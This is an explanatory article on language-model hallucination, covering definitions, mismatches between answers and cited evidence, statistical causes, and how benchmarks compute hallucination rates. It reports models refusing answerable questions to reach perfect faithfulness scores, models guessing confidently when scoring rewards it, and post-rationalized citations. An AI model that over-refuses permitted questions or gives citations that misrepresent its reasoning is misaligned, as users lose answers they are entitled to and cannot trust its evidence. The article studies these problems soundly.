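# Hallucination in language models and disagreement between their answers and their evidence

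## What are hallucination and internal inconsistency?

Hallucination is content that a language model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was told to use. Internal inconsistency means that one part of a model's output contradicts another. Either can occur alone. For example, a model can repeat the same falsehood consistently, or give a correct answer next to a quotation that doesn't support it.

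A language model is a program that writes text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it better predicts each word from the words before it. They then train it further to behave as an assistant. To answer a user, the program computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. It does not consult a reference work during this process, so whatever it can recall about the world without a document comes from the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge; a plainer term is model memory.

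Language models have gaps in their memory that are not visible in their answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date is a hallucination, and together they are a small example of inconsistency between repeated answers.

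In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents that seem relevant to the question, and the system adds them to the model's input along with the question. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, describes this as a move from a closed-book to an open-book setting. Its example is the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court's school desegregation ruling. A closed-book model has to answer from memory, and for a more obscure case it may give a realistic-looking but wrong year. A RAG system retrieves the court record before answering, but the model can still misread the record, and its memory can still influence the answer.

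### What counts as a hallucination

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes the everyday sense of hallucination from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, a "plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers had earlier used the word for a translation unrelated to the source sentence, whether or not the translation was true.

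A model's statement can be judged by its factuality, which is its agreement with the world, or by its source faithfulness, which is its agreement with the document the model received. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the two conflict. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

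Summarization research also supplied the usual division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One article reported Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London and mentioned Sadiq Khan as a likely rival. A system's summary called Khan a former mayor, which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic. A third gave the election year as 2016, which is correct but not in the article. The journalist's original summary also included the year.

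Researchers disagree about how to treat true additions of this kind. Maynez and colleagues would accept them when they improve a summary, although they found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were erroneous. In *HALOGEN*, a test suite covering nine kinds of task, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) count a true but unsupported statement as a hallucination whenever the task is to work from a given text.

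"Extrinsic" has since changed its meaning. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) apply it to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and they separate hallucination from factuality. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo 2021, the answer is false, but by their definition it is not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. If a user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where they took place according to that document, the answer "Paris" is true but is a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. They separate the two because judging factuality requires an outside authority, which may be hard to find or open to dispute, whereas training data and input are fixed. But outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues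 have to assume that it includes Wikipedia and write questions from that, which makes their test fairly close to an ordinary test of facts. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar definition of hallucination, as output not grounded in the training data or prompt, but work with plausible falsehoods. They use "extrinsic" for errors that contradict either the training data or external reality.

Companies have their own reasons for choosing a definition. Magesh and colleagues found one Thomson Reuters executive who appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and statutes, and another who used it for any plausible response that is completely false. LexisNexis, a rival legal publisher, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. This is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When the researchers asked the LexisNexis tool for notable opinions by a judge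 who never existed, it returned a real case that another judge had decided.

Liu and colleagues try to organize the competing definitions by making the assumptions behind each one explicit. An evaluator specifies a reference world W, which fixes what is true (a source document, a database, the real world), a view V, which is the part of W available to the model, and a conflict policy P, which determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. A truth function T then labels every claim c in the model's output as true, false or unknown, given the input x. The output is a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim. In the Sherlock Holmes dispute, the answer depends on whether P lets the passage override general knowledge. The scheme does not fully cover the older definitions, because an addition that the source neither confirms nor contradicts can be labelled "unknown"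 and so not count as a hallucination, while Maynez and colleagues would count it. Still, the scheme explains why two hallucination rates may not be comparable. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) similarly argues that the choice of definition shapes what benchmarks measure.

Some researchers dislike the word "hallucination" because in people it means a false perception, and a language model that writes a wrong birthday has not perceived anything. "Confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive, seems closer. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. They argue that a model's true statements are as accidental as its false ones. That describes the birthday guesses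 well, but it applies less obviously to a model that finds a figure in a document and copies it correctly.

### Answer and evidence as separate outputs

A model that works from documents often returns evidence with its answer, such as a quotation, a passage, a region of a page or a citation. The answer is usually abstractive, meaning that the model writes it in its own words. A quotation is supposed to be extractive, meaning that it is copied word for word from the source.

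In an invented example, a report on a clinical trial contains the sentence "The trial enrolled 212 patients" and, a page later, "In total, 198 patients completed the trial." A user gives the report to a model, asks how many patients completed the trial, and requests a supporting quotation. The model answers "198" and quotes the enrolment sentence. The answer is correct and the quotation is genuine, but the quotation doesn't support the answer because it gives the number of patients who enrolled, not the number who completed the trial.

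The answer and the evidence can each be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. In the table, "right evidence" means the passage that settles the question.

| Answer | Evidence | What the model returns (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | "198", with "In total, 198 patients completed the trial." |
| Right | Wrong | "198", with "The trial enrolled 212 patients." |
| Wrong | Right | "212", with "In total, 198 patients completed the trial." |
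| Wrong | Wrong | "212", with "The trial enrolled 212 patients." |

When only the answer or only the quotation is wrong, their numbers differ, and a reader can see that something is wrong without opening the report. When the model answers "212" and quotes the enrolment sentence, the numbers match, though a careful reader would notice that the sentence counts patients who enrolled, not those who completed the trial. If the model instead invents the quotation "212 patients completed the trial," the quotation fully supports the answer, and both are false. Checking an answer against its evidence can therefore expose an error, but an answer that passes the check may still be false.

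Genuine quotations can mislead in the same way. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that supports its answers with verbatim quotations from web pages. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Human raters judged the answer plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a question set that invites popular misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% of the same answers truthful and informative when they assessed them without the quotations. Part of that gap arises because the system must quote something. If no web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, the system has no quotation to support the true answer.

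Magesh and colleagues use a similar grid for legal research. Asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, a tool might answer yes and cite *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, or answer yes and cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning. They call the second answer misgrounded and count it as a hallucination even though the answer is correct. They reason that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open the source and understand it to notice them. They use "ungrounded" only for answers without citations; a broader use of the word covers any statement, true or false, that its cited sources do not fully support.

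They grade the evidence only when the answer is correct, so all wrong answers fall into one class. That is enough for a lawyer deciding whether to rely on a tool, but it discards information that would help someone trying to repair it. An answer of "212" beside the completion sentence suggests that the model found the right passage and then made a mistake, while "212" beside the enrolment sentence suggests that it never found the passage.

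*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents, introduced the term "attribution hallucination" for a correct answer that cites the wrong place. Earlier benchmarks of this type mostly scored only the answer, so a correct answer could earn full marks whatever passage it cited. The term's meaning is not settled. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) uses it for citations to publications that do not exist or that the model misrepresents.

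### The ways evidence can fail

"Wrong evidence" covers several faults, and a piece of evidence can be free of one and still have another.

**The source may not exist.** A model might cite a five-year follow-up to the invented trial, though nobody ran one. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider a nonexistent source relatively easy to spot, and note that early versions of ChatGPT, which had no retrieval, commonly produced broken links and invented titles and authors. Ravichander and colleagues look up the titles of cited papers in a scholarly index, but point out that a model can still attach a false claim to a real paper.

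**The quoted words may not be in the source.** If the model puts "198 of the 212 patients finished" in quotation marks, the substance is accurate, but the sentence appears nowhere in the report. Software can catch this by comparing strings, or prevent it by restricting what the model can quote. Menick and colleagues restricted GopherCite so that inside a quotation it could produce only exact text from the retrieved pages. Without that restriction, their largest model produced exact quotations about 75% of the time after a short round of training. The restriction guarantees only the wording, so it would still allow the enrolment sentence.

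**The passage a model cites may not support its answer.** A passage entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is true. Researchers call a citation correct when the cited source entails the statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing this by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the passage and s is the statement. The test does not assess whether P is itself accurate.

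One has to write out the statement in full before applying this test, because "198" on its own cannot be supported or unsupported. Here the full statement is "198 patients completed the trial", and the quoted enrolment sentence does not support it. Support can also require some reasoning. Rashkin and colleagues accept that a passage giving George Harrison's date of birth and an album's release date supports a statement of his age when the album was released. Similarly, "14 patients did not complete the trial" follows from the enrolment and completion sentences together but from neither alone, so a model that quoted only one of them would have given incomplete evidence.

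**The model may not have used the source it cites.** Citation faithfulness, as Wallat and colleagues formally define it, requires that the cited document both support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. A model may meet only the second condition, by drawing on a passage that does not contain what it states. In the opposite case, post-rationalization, the model reaches an answer without the source and then attaches a plausible citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe this as citing whatever passage looks close enough.

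Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Germany. One retrieved document identifies Berlin as the capital, and another praises its nightlife. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory and cites the nightlife document, the citation shows that the answer didn't come from that document. If it cites the document about the capital, its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document. Distinguishing the two requires tests that examine how the model arrived at its answer.

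## Why do language models hallucinate?

Language models hallucinate partly because of how they learn and partly because of how developers grade them. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text, which leads it to produce false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Later training could teach it to abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that. Kalai and colleagues set out this account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the account for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and added an experiment on four commercial models.

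### Errors from imitating text

Models repeat some of the falsehoods in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if all of that text were true. Their proof compares writing text with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

They call this task Is-It-Valid. Suppose there are v valid texts and e erroneous ones, all of them plausible. Half of the test consists of valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in real writing, and half consists of random errors. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text if that probability is above 1/e and rejects it otherwise. The result is a lower bound on the model's errors:

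error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − v/e − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an erroneous text, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong. The term δ is the difference between the share of real writing above the 1/e threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with the model's output. Each erroneous text makes up 1/(2e) of the test, but the model wrongly accepts one only if it writes that text with a probability above 1/e, which is more than twice as much. For valid texts that the model wrongly rejects, suppose a share b of real writing falls at or below this threshold. Rejecting it adds b/2 to the model's error rate on the test. At least b − δ of the model's own output must also fall at or below the threshold. Valid texts there can make up at most v/e of the model's output,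 because there are only v of them and each has a probability of at most 1/e, so at least b − δ − v/e of the output is erroneous.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. In an invented example, a person's birthday is missing from the training data, so the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so δ is 0 and the model classifies every date as invalid. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model generates a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

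v/e is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For a true-or-false question it equals 1, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

The term δ is a weak measure of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining should make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down, and a model trained to an optimum has no such easy improvement left.

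The comparison is useful because researchers already know a good deal about why classifiers fail. Sometimes there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, and sometimes the model is badly suited to the task. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

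### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how many appear exactly once in the training data. Alan Turing devised the underlying estimate. The share of a sample made up of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear once, about a fifth of future mentions will concern people whose birthdays aren't in the data, and a model that imitates real writing will still give dates for them.

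For a collection of N training examples, Kalai and colleagues show that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/e − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and e is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If s is 20%, e is 364 wrong dates and there are a billion examples, the bound is about 18.9% minus δ. With a million examples it falls to about 7.7% minus δ, because the third term alone subtracts almost 12 percentage points. They also give an efficient, calibrated learning method whose error rate exceeds s by at most 13/√N, so with many examples the bound cannot be much higher.

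*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* had proved an earlier version of the bound that left out prompts and abstention. Its example of a fact without a pattern is that someone called Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Titles of academic papers recur on personal web pages, in indexes and in other papers' references, so the theory gives no statistical reason for models to invent them. Yet invented references were among the most notorious early hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store all the titles. The bound is a minimum, and other causes can push the error rate well above it.

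*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's lower bound makes hallucination unavoidable only when the probability of unseen facts exceeds an error term, and otherwise implies nothing. The paper derives new lower bounds to complement theirs.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship between one-off facts and hallucination on models small enough to control. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the share of one-off records because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from that share.

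They then deliberately made models miscalibrated. They trained T5-Small, a small language model from Google, on synthetic biographies and repeated 5% of them ten times late in training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40% because the model became overconfident about the repeated biographies and wrote less about what it was uncertain of. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly. The timing of the repetition mattered in a way the theory does not predict. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

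These results support the theory for artificial facts and small models, but nobody has measured the share of facts that appear only once in a frontier model's training data and compared it with that model's errors. Kalai and Vempala also reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

### Errors when the correct fact was in the training data

A language model can get a fact wrong even when the correct fact is in its training data. Ravichander and colleagues traced hallucinations from their HALOGEN tests back to large collections of training text and sorted them into three types. In type A, the correct fact was in the data. In type B, the error came from a false statement in the data or a true one taken out of context. Type C errors are fabrications, with neither the correct fact nor a basis for the error in the data.

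They took 500 cases in which models had given the wrong university or college for a US senator. For Meta's Llama models, the correct information was commonly present in C4, a public collection of web pages, which makes these type A errors. But they checked whether a fact appeared, not how often, so some of these facts may have appeared only once, like those Kalai and colleagues describe.

By contrast, when models wrote programs that imported packages missing from the public Python index, the packages' names often appeared in the training text. This was true of 21 of the 29 packages (72%) that Llama-3-70B invented and 28 of the 73 (38%) that OLMo invented. The models had reproduced real names in a setting where they didn't work. Some were the names of files inside one programmer's own project, and others were the names of obsolete packages or parts of larger ones.

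Ravichander and colleagues also asked models about meetings between historical figures whose lifetimes never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Some models described the meetings, although the two names rarely appeared together in the training documents. In these cases, the question introduced the falsehood and the model elaborated on it.

OLMo was the only model in the package study with disclosed training data. For the others, the researchers substituted public collections, and finding a statement in such a collection does not prove that it caused an error. Missing knowledge can't explain all the errors they found, however. They examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the better models, which had been given the full article. In 83 cases the model misrepresented something in the article, and in the other 17 it added something from outside.

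### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce hallucination, and they use benchmark scores to choose between versions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might give some credit, but its instructions suggest a lower mark for an unhelpful reply than for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

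SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on it:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

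Kalai and colleagues propose putting the penalty for a wrong answer into the question. The evaluator picks a confidence target t between 0 and 1 and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

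which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of 0. Setting t = 0 removes the penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

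Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. It is less common to tell the model the penalty, and Kalai and colleagues want this done in the main benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests that few developers optimize for.

The *Nature* version tests whether the change would make a simple safeguard look worthwhile. The model answers a question twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The test used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

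The experiment changed the questions and the scoring but not the training. It shows that scoring by accuracy makes a useful safeguard look harmful, which suggests that developers under competitive pressure would leave it out. It does not show how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmarks, which would require training comparable models under each scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence target, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

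### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Training can also reward guessing. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high scores become more likely, and developers use it to train reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. If the score counts only right answers, the model earns a reward for a lucky guess but not for saying "I don't know."

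Song, Shi and Zhao found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) that standard reinforcement training could make models more than 80% less likely to decline mathematics problems that had no answer. Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones restored much of their tendency to decline.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions in PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures, and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for o1, an earlier reasoning model. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1 (59% against 47%). OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Since o1 also reasons at length, long reasoning can't by itself explain the rise in hallucinations. GPT-5-mini, another reasoning model, abstained on most SimpleQA questions.

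Reasoning helps when the model can work out the answer. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's difficulty partly to the fact that models read text in fragments, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. But reasoning cannot produce a birthday that was never in the training data, so a reasoning model asked for one must still guess or abstain.

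Other uses of reinforcement learning have reduced falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. In those cases, the training text contained the falsehood and people could recognize it.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues write in a summary for OpenAI's website that a language model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. They call it a misconception that models will always hallucinate, though people sometimes cite these theorems as proof of it. Kalai and Vempala also warned against that reading in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", even though the title suggests it.

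Their preprint gives a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it gave only stored answers, worked out well-formed sums and otherwise replied "I don't know". This is consistent with the bound because δ can be large. Suppose that real writing about a person's birthday nearly always gives a date, while the model always abstains. Almost all of the model's output then lies above the threshold and almost no real writing does, so δ is close to 1. The bound drops below zero and no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

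The theorem applies to models that reproduce the statistics of text, which pretraining encourages and later training can undo. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, its probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A model can stop matching the statistics of text without becoming a worse judge of its own answers. For example, a model that abstains whenever it has less than a 75% chance of being right needs a good estimate of that chance, but its output will not resemble ordinary writing, in which people seldom admit ignorance.

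Adding more admissions of ignorance to the pretraining text would not be enough, because the bound already accounts for them. A model that imitates such text learns when the writers lacked information, which can differ from when the model itself lacks it.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that every language model must hallucinate. It defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the correct output for every input. The proof lists the possible models and constructs a function that differs from the first model on the first input, from the second model on the second input, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one input. The proof is sound, but it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the function's output is something else. It therefore limits how much a model can answer correctly, but doesn't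 show that a model must state falsehoods.

Abstaining makes a model less useful. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some valid output. A model that never hallucinates would have to leave unanswered some questions that a model that guesses more often would get right.

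None of this makes errors unavoidable when a model works from a document. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* finds no clear statistical reason for errors in that setting, since one could check each statement against the document and discard any that it doesn't support.

### Features for familiar names

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal signal of what it can recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found one such signal in the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. It used sparse autoencoders, which break these numbers down into a larger set of features, each active only on certain kinds of input. Some of these features indicate whether the model recognizes a name, such as that of an athlete or a film.

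By altering these features while the model was running, the researchers could make it refuse questions about names it recognized, or invent details about unfamiliar names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features therefore influence whether the model answers. They also appear to disrupt the components that normally carry facts about a name to the point where the model writes its answer. The autoencoders came from a base model, which had only been through pretraining, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that later training used a signal that already existed.

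In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. When the prompt contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress them and the model answers. When the prompt names an invented person, Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model answered, fairly consistently, that he played chess.

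On this account, a model can hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model can't recall the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The features had responded to a familiar name, which is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer than a memory of his publications would be.

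This evidence comes from a few models and simple questions about named people and things. It is of little use for explaining errors in long documents or calculations, where recognizing a name is not the difficulty. The Anthropic researchers reported that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

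## How often do current models hallucinate, and why do the published rates differ?

No single figure describes how often current models hallucinate. Published rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 family range from about 1% to more than 70%. The low figure comes from LongFact, which tests long answers on well-documented topics, and the high one comes from HalluHard, which has harder questions and requires citations. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites the first figure and reports the second from its own measurements. The two tests also count different things as errors. Other tests differ in the total they divide errors by, which can change a rate severalfold even when the answers are the same.

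### What the rate is a share of

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 30. Its wrong answers make up 10% of all the questions, 14% of the 70 it attempted, and 25% of the 40 it did not get right. Any of these figures could be published as the model's hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a company that compares AI models, uses the last of the three, dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. The aim is to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The current version has 3,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities.

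This rate can rise when a model improves. If the model in the example learned the answers to the 30 questions it had declined, it would get 90 right and 10 wrong. It would still answer 10% of all the questions incorrectly, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience would rise from 25% to 100%.

The results from autumn 2026 include a real case of this kind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 11%, and the highest net score, at 54 against Fable's 46. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as that description implies, a model's accuracy is (n + h)/(1 + h), where n is its net score and h is its hallucination rate, both written as fractions. For Carbon this is 0.65/1.11, or about 59%.

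| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

(The figures are rounded.) Fable got more questions right, but when it didn't get a question right, it had usually given a wrong answer, while Carbon had usually declined to answer. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful an error is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50% in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. With no penalty, Fable scores 68 and Carbon 59. With a penalty of 3 points, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 and Fable about 2, although a model told about the penalty might decline more often.

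News reports tend to omit or misstate the denominator of a hallucination rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. The benchmark's page gives 11% for Carbon and 4% for a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Both rates are shares of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so a model that got half the questions right and had a rate of 4.2% would be wrong on only 2.1% of all questions.

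Scores have improved a great deal in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, leading models had net scores only slightly above 0. Anthropic's models then stood out for low hallucination rates and xAI's Grok 4 for accuracy. A year later, an Anthropic model led on accuracy and Google's models had the lowest hallucination rates. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions. Version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing old and new scores directly probably understates the improvement.

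Developers could train on the public questions, but there is little sign that this has distorted the ranking. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points and were almost perfectly correlated. Changing the grader can also change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched some of its automated checks to a newer model, which changed most models' scores on its overall index by less than a point and one model's by 2.7 points.

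### Why refusing can earn a perfect score

The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience means little alone, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, the best possible. Its accuracy and net score would also be 0%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test contributes 10% of the company's overall index and the hallucination rate another 5%, so a model that declined every question would still earn the full 5% for its hallucination rate.

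In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) observed something similar with long documents. They inserted invented facts about the characters into Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, so that models could not answer from memory. Some questions asked for an inserted fact, some for an inference from the inserted facts, and some for information that was not in the text. They tested each model with an ordinary prompt and again with one instructing it to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" where appropriate and not to make anything up. The faithfulness score measures how often a model avoids making something up.

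The stricter prompt raised GPT-5-mini's faithfulness from 73% to 90% on the longest text the model could accept. But the model also started refusing questions whose answers were in the text, so the share of inserted facts it found fell from 89% to 72%, and its score on inferences fell from 88% to 68%.

The effect was most extreme when the researchers scattered ten facts around the middle of the text. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini found 60% of the facts and scored 80% on faithfulness. With the stricter prompt, it found none of them, drew none of the inferences and scored 100% on faithfulness. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "Faithfulness Masking", because the perfect score hides that the model has stopped being useful. These results come from a single set of 30 questions for each prompt, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the problem with the metric does not depend on them.

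The stricter prompt affected other models differently. DeepSeek-V3.2's faithfulness rose from 86.7% to 91.2% across all text lengths, while the share of facts it found fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed on any measure. Telling these cases apart requires both the faithfulness score and the share of answerable questions the model answered correctly.

### Claims, citations and whole replies

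HalluHard tests language models in three-turn conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

For the first three subjects, an automated grader built on GPT-5-mini picks out individual claims and looks for the cited sources. It can open the full text, including PDFs, while older graders read only search-engine snippets. It then checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim, and counts the claim as a hallucination if either check fails. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper stresses that the answers should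 not change over time.

HalluHard's rate therefore largely measures whether a model's citations support its claims. It counts a true claim as a hallucination if the citation doesn't support it, whereas AA-Omniscience would mark the answer right. This is one reason HalluHard's rates are so high, and a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the model's claims are false.

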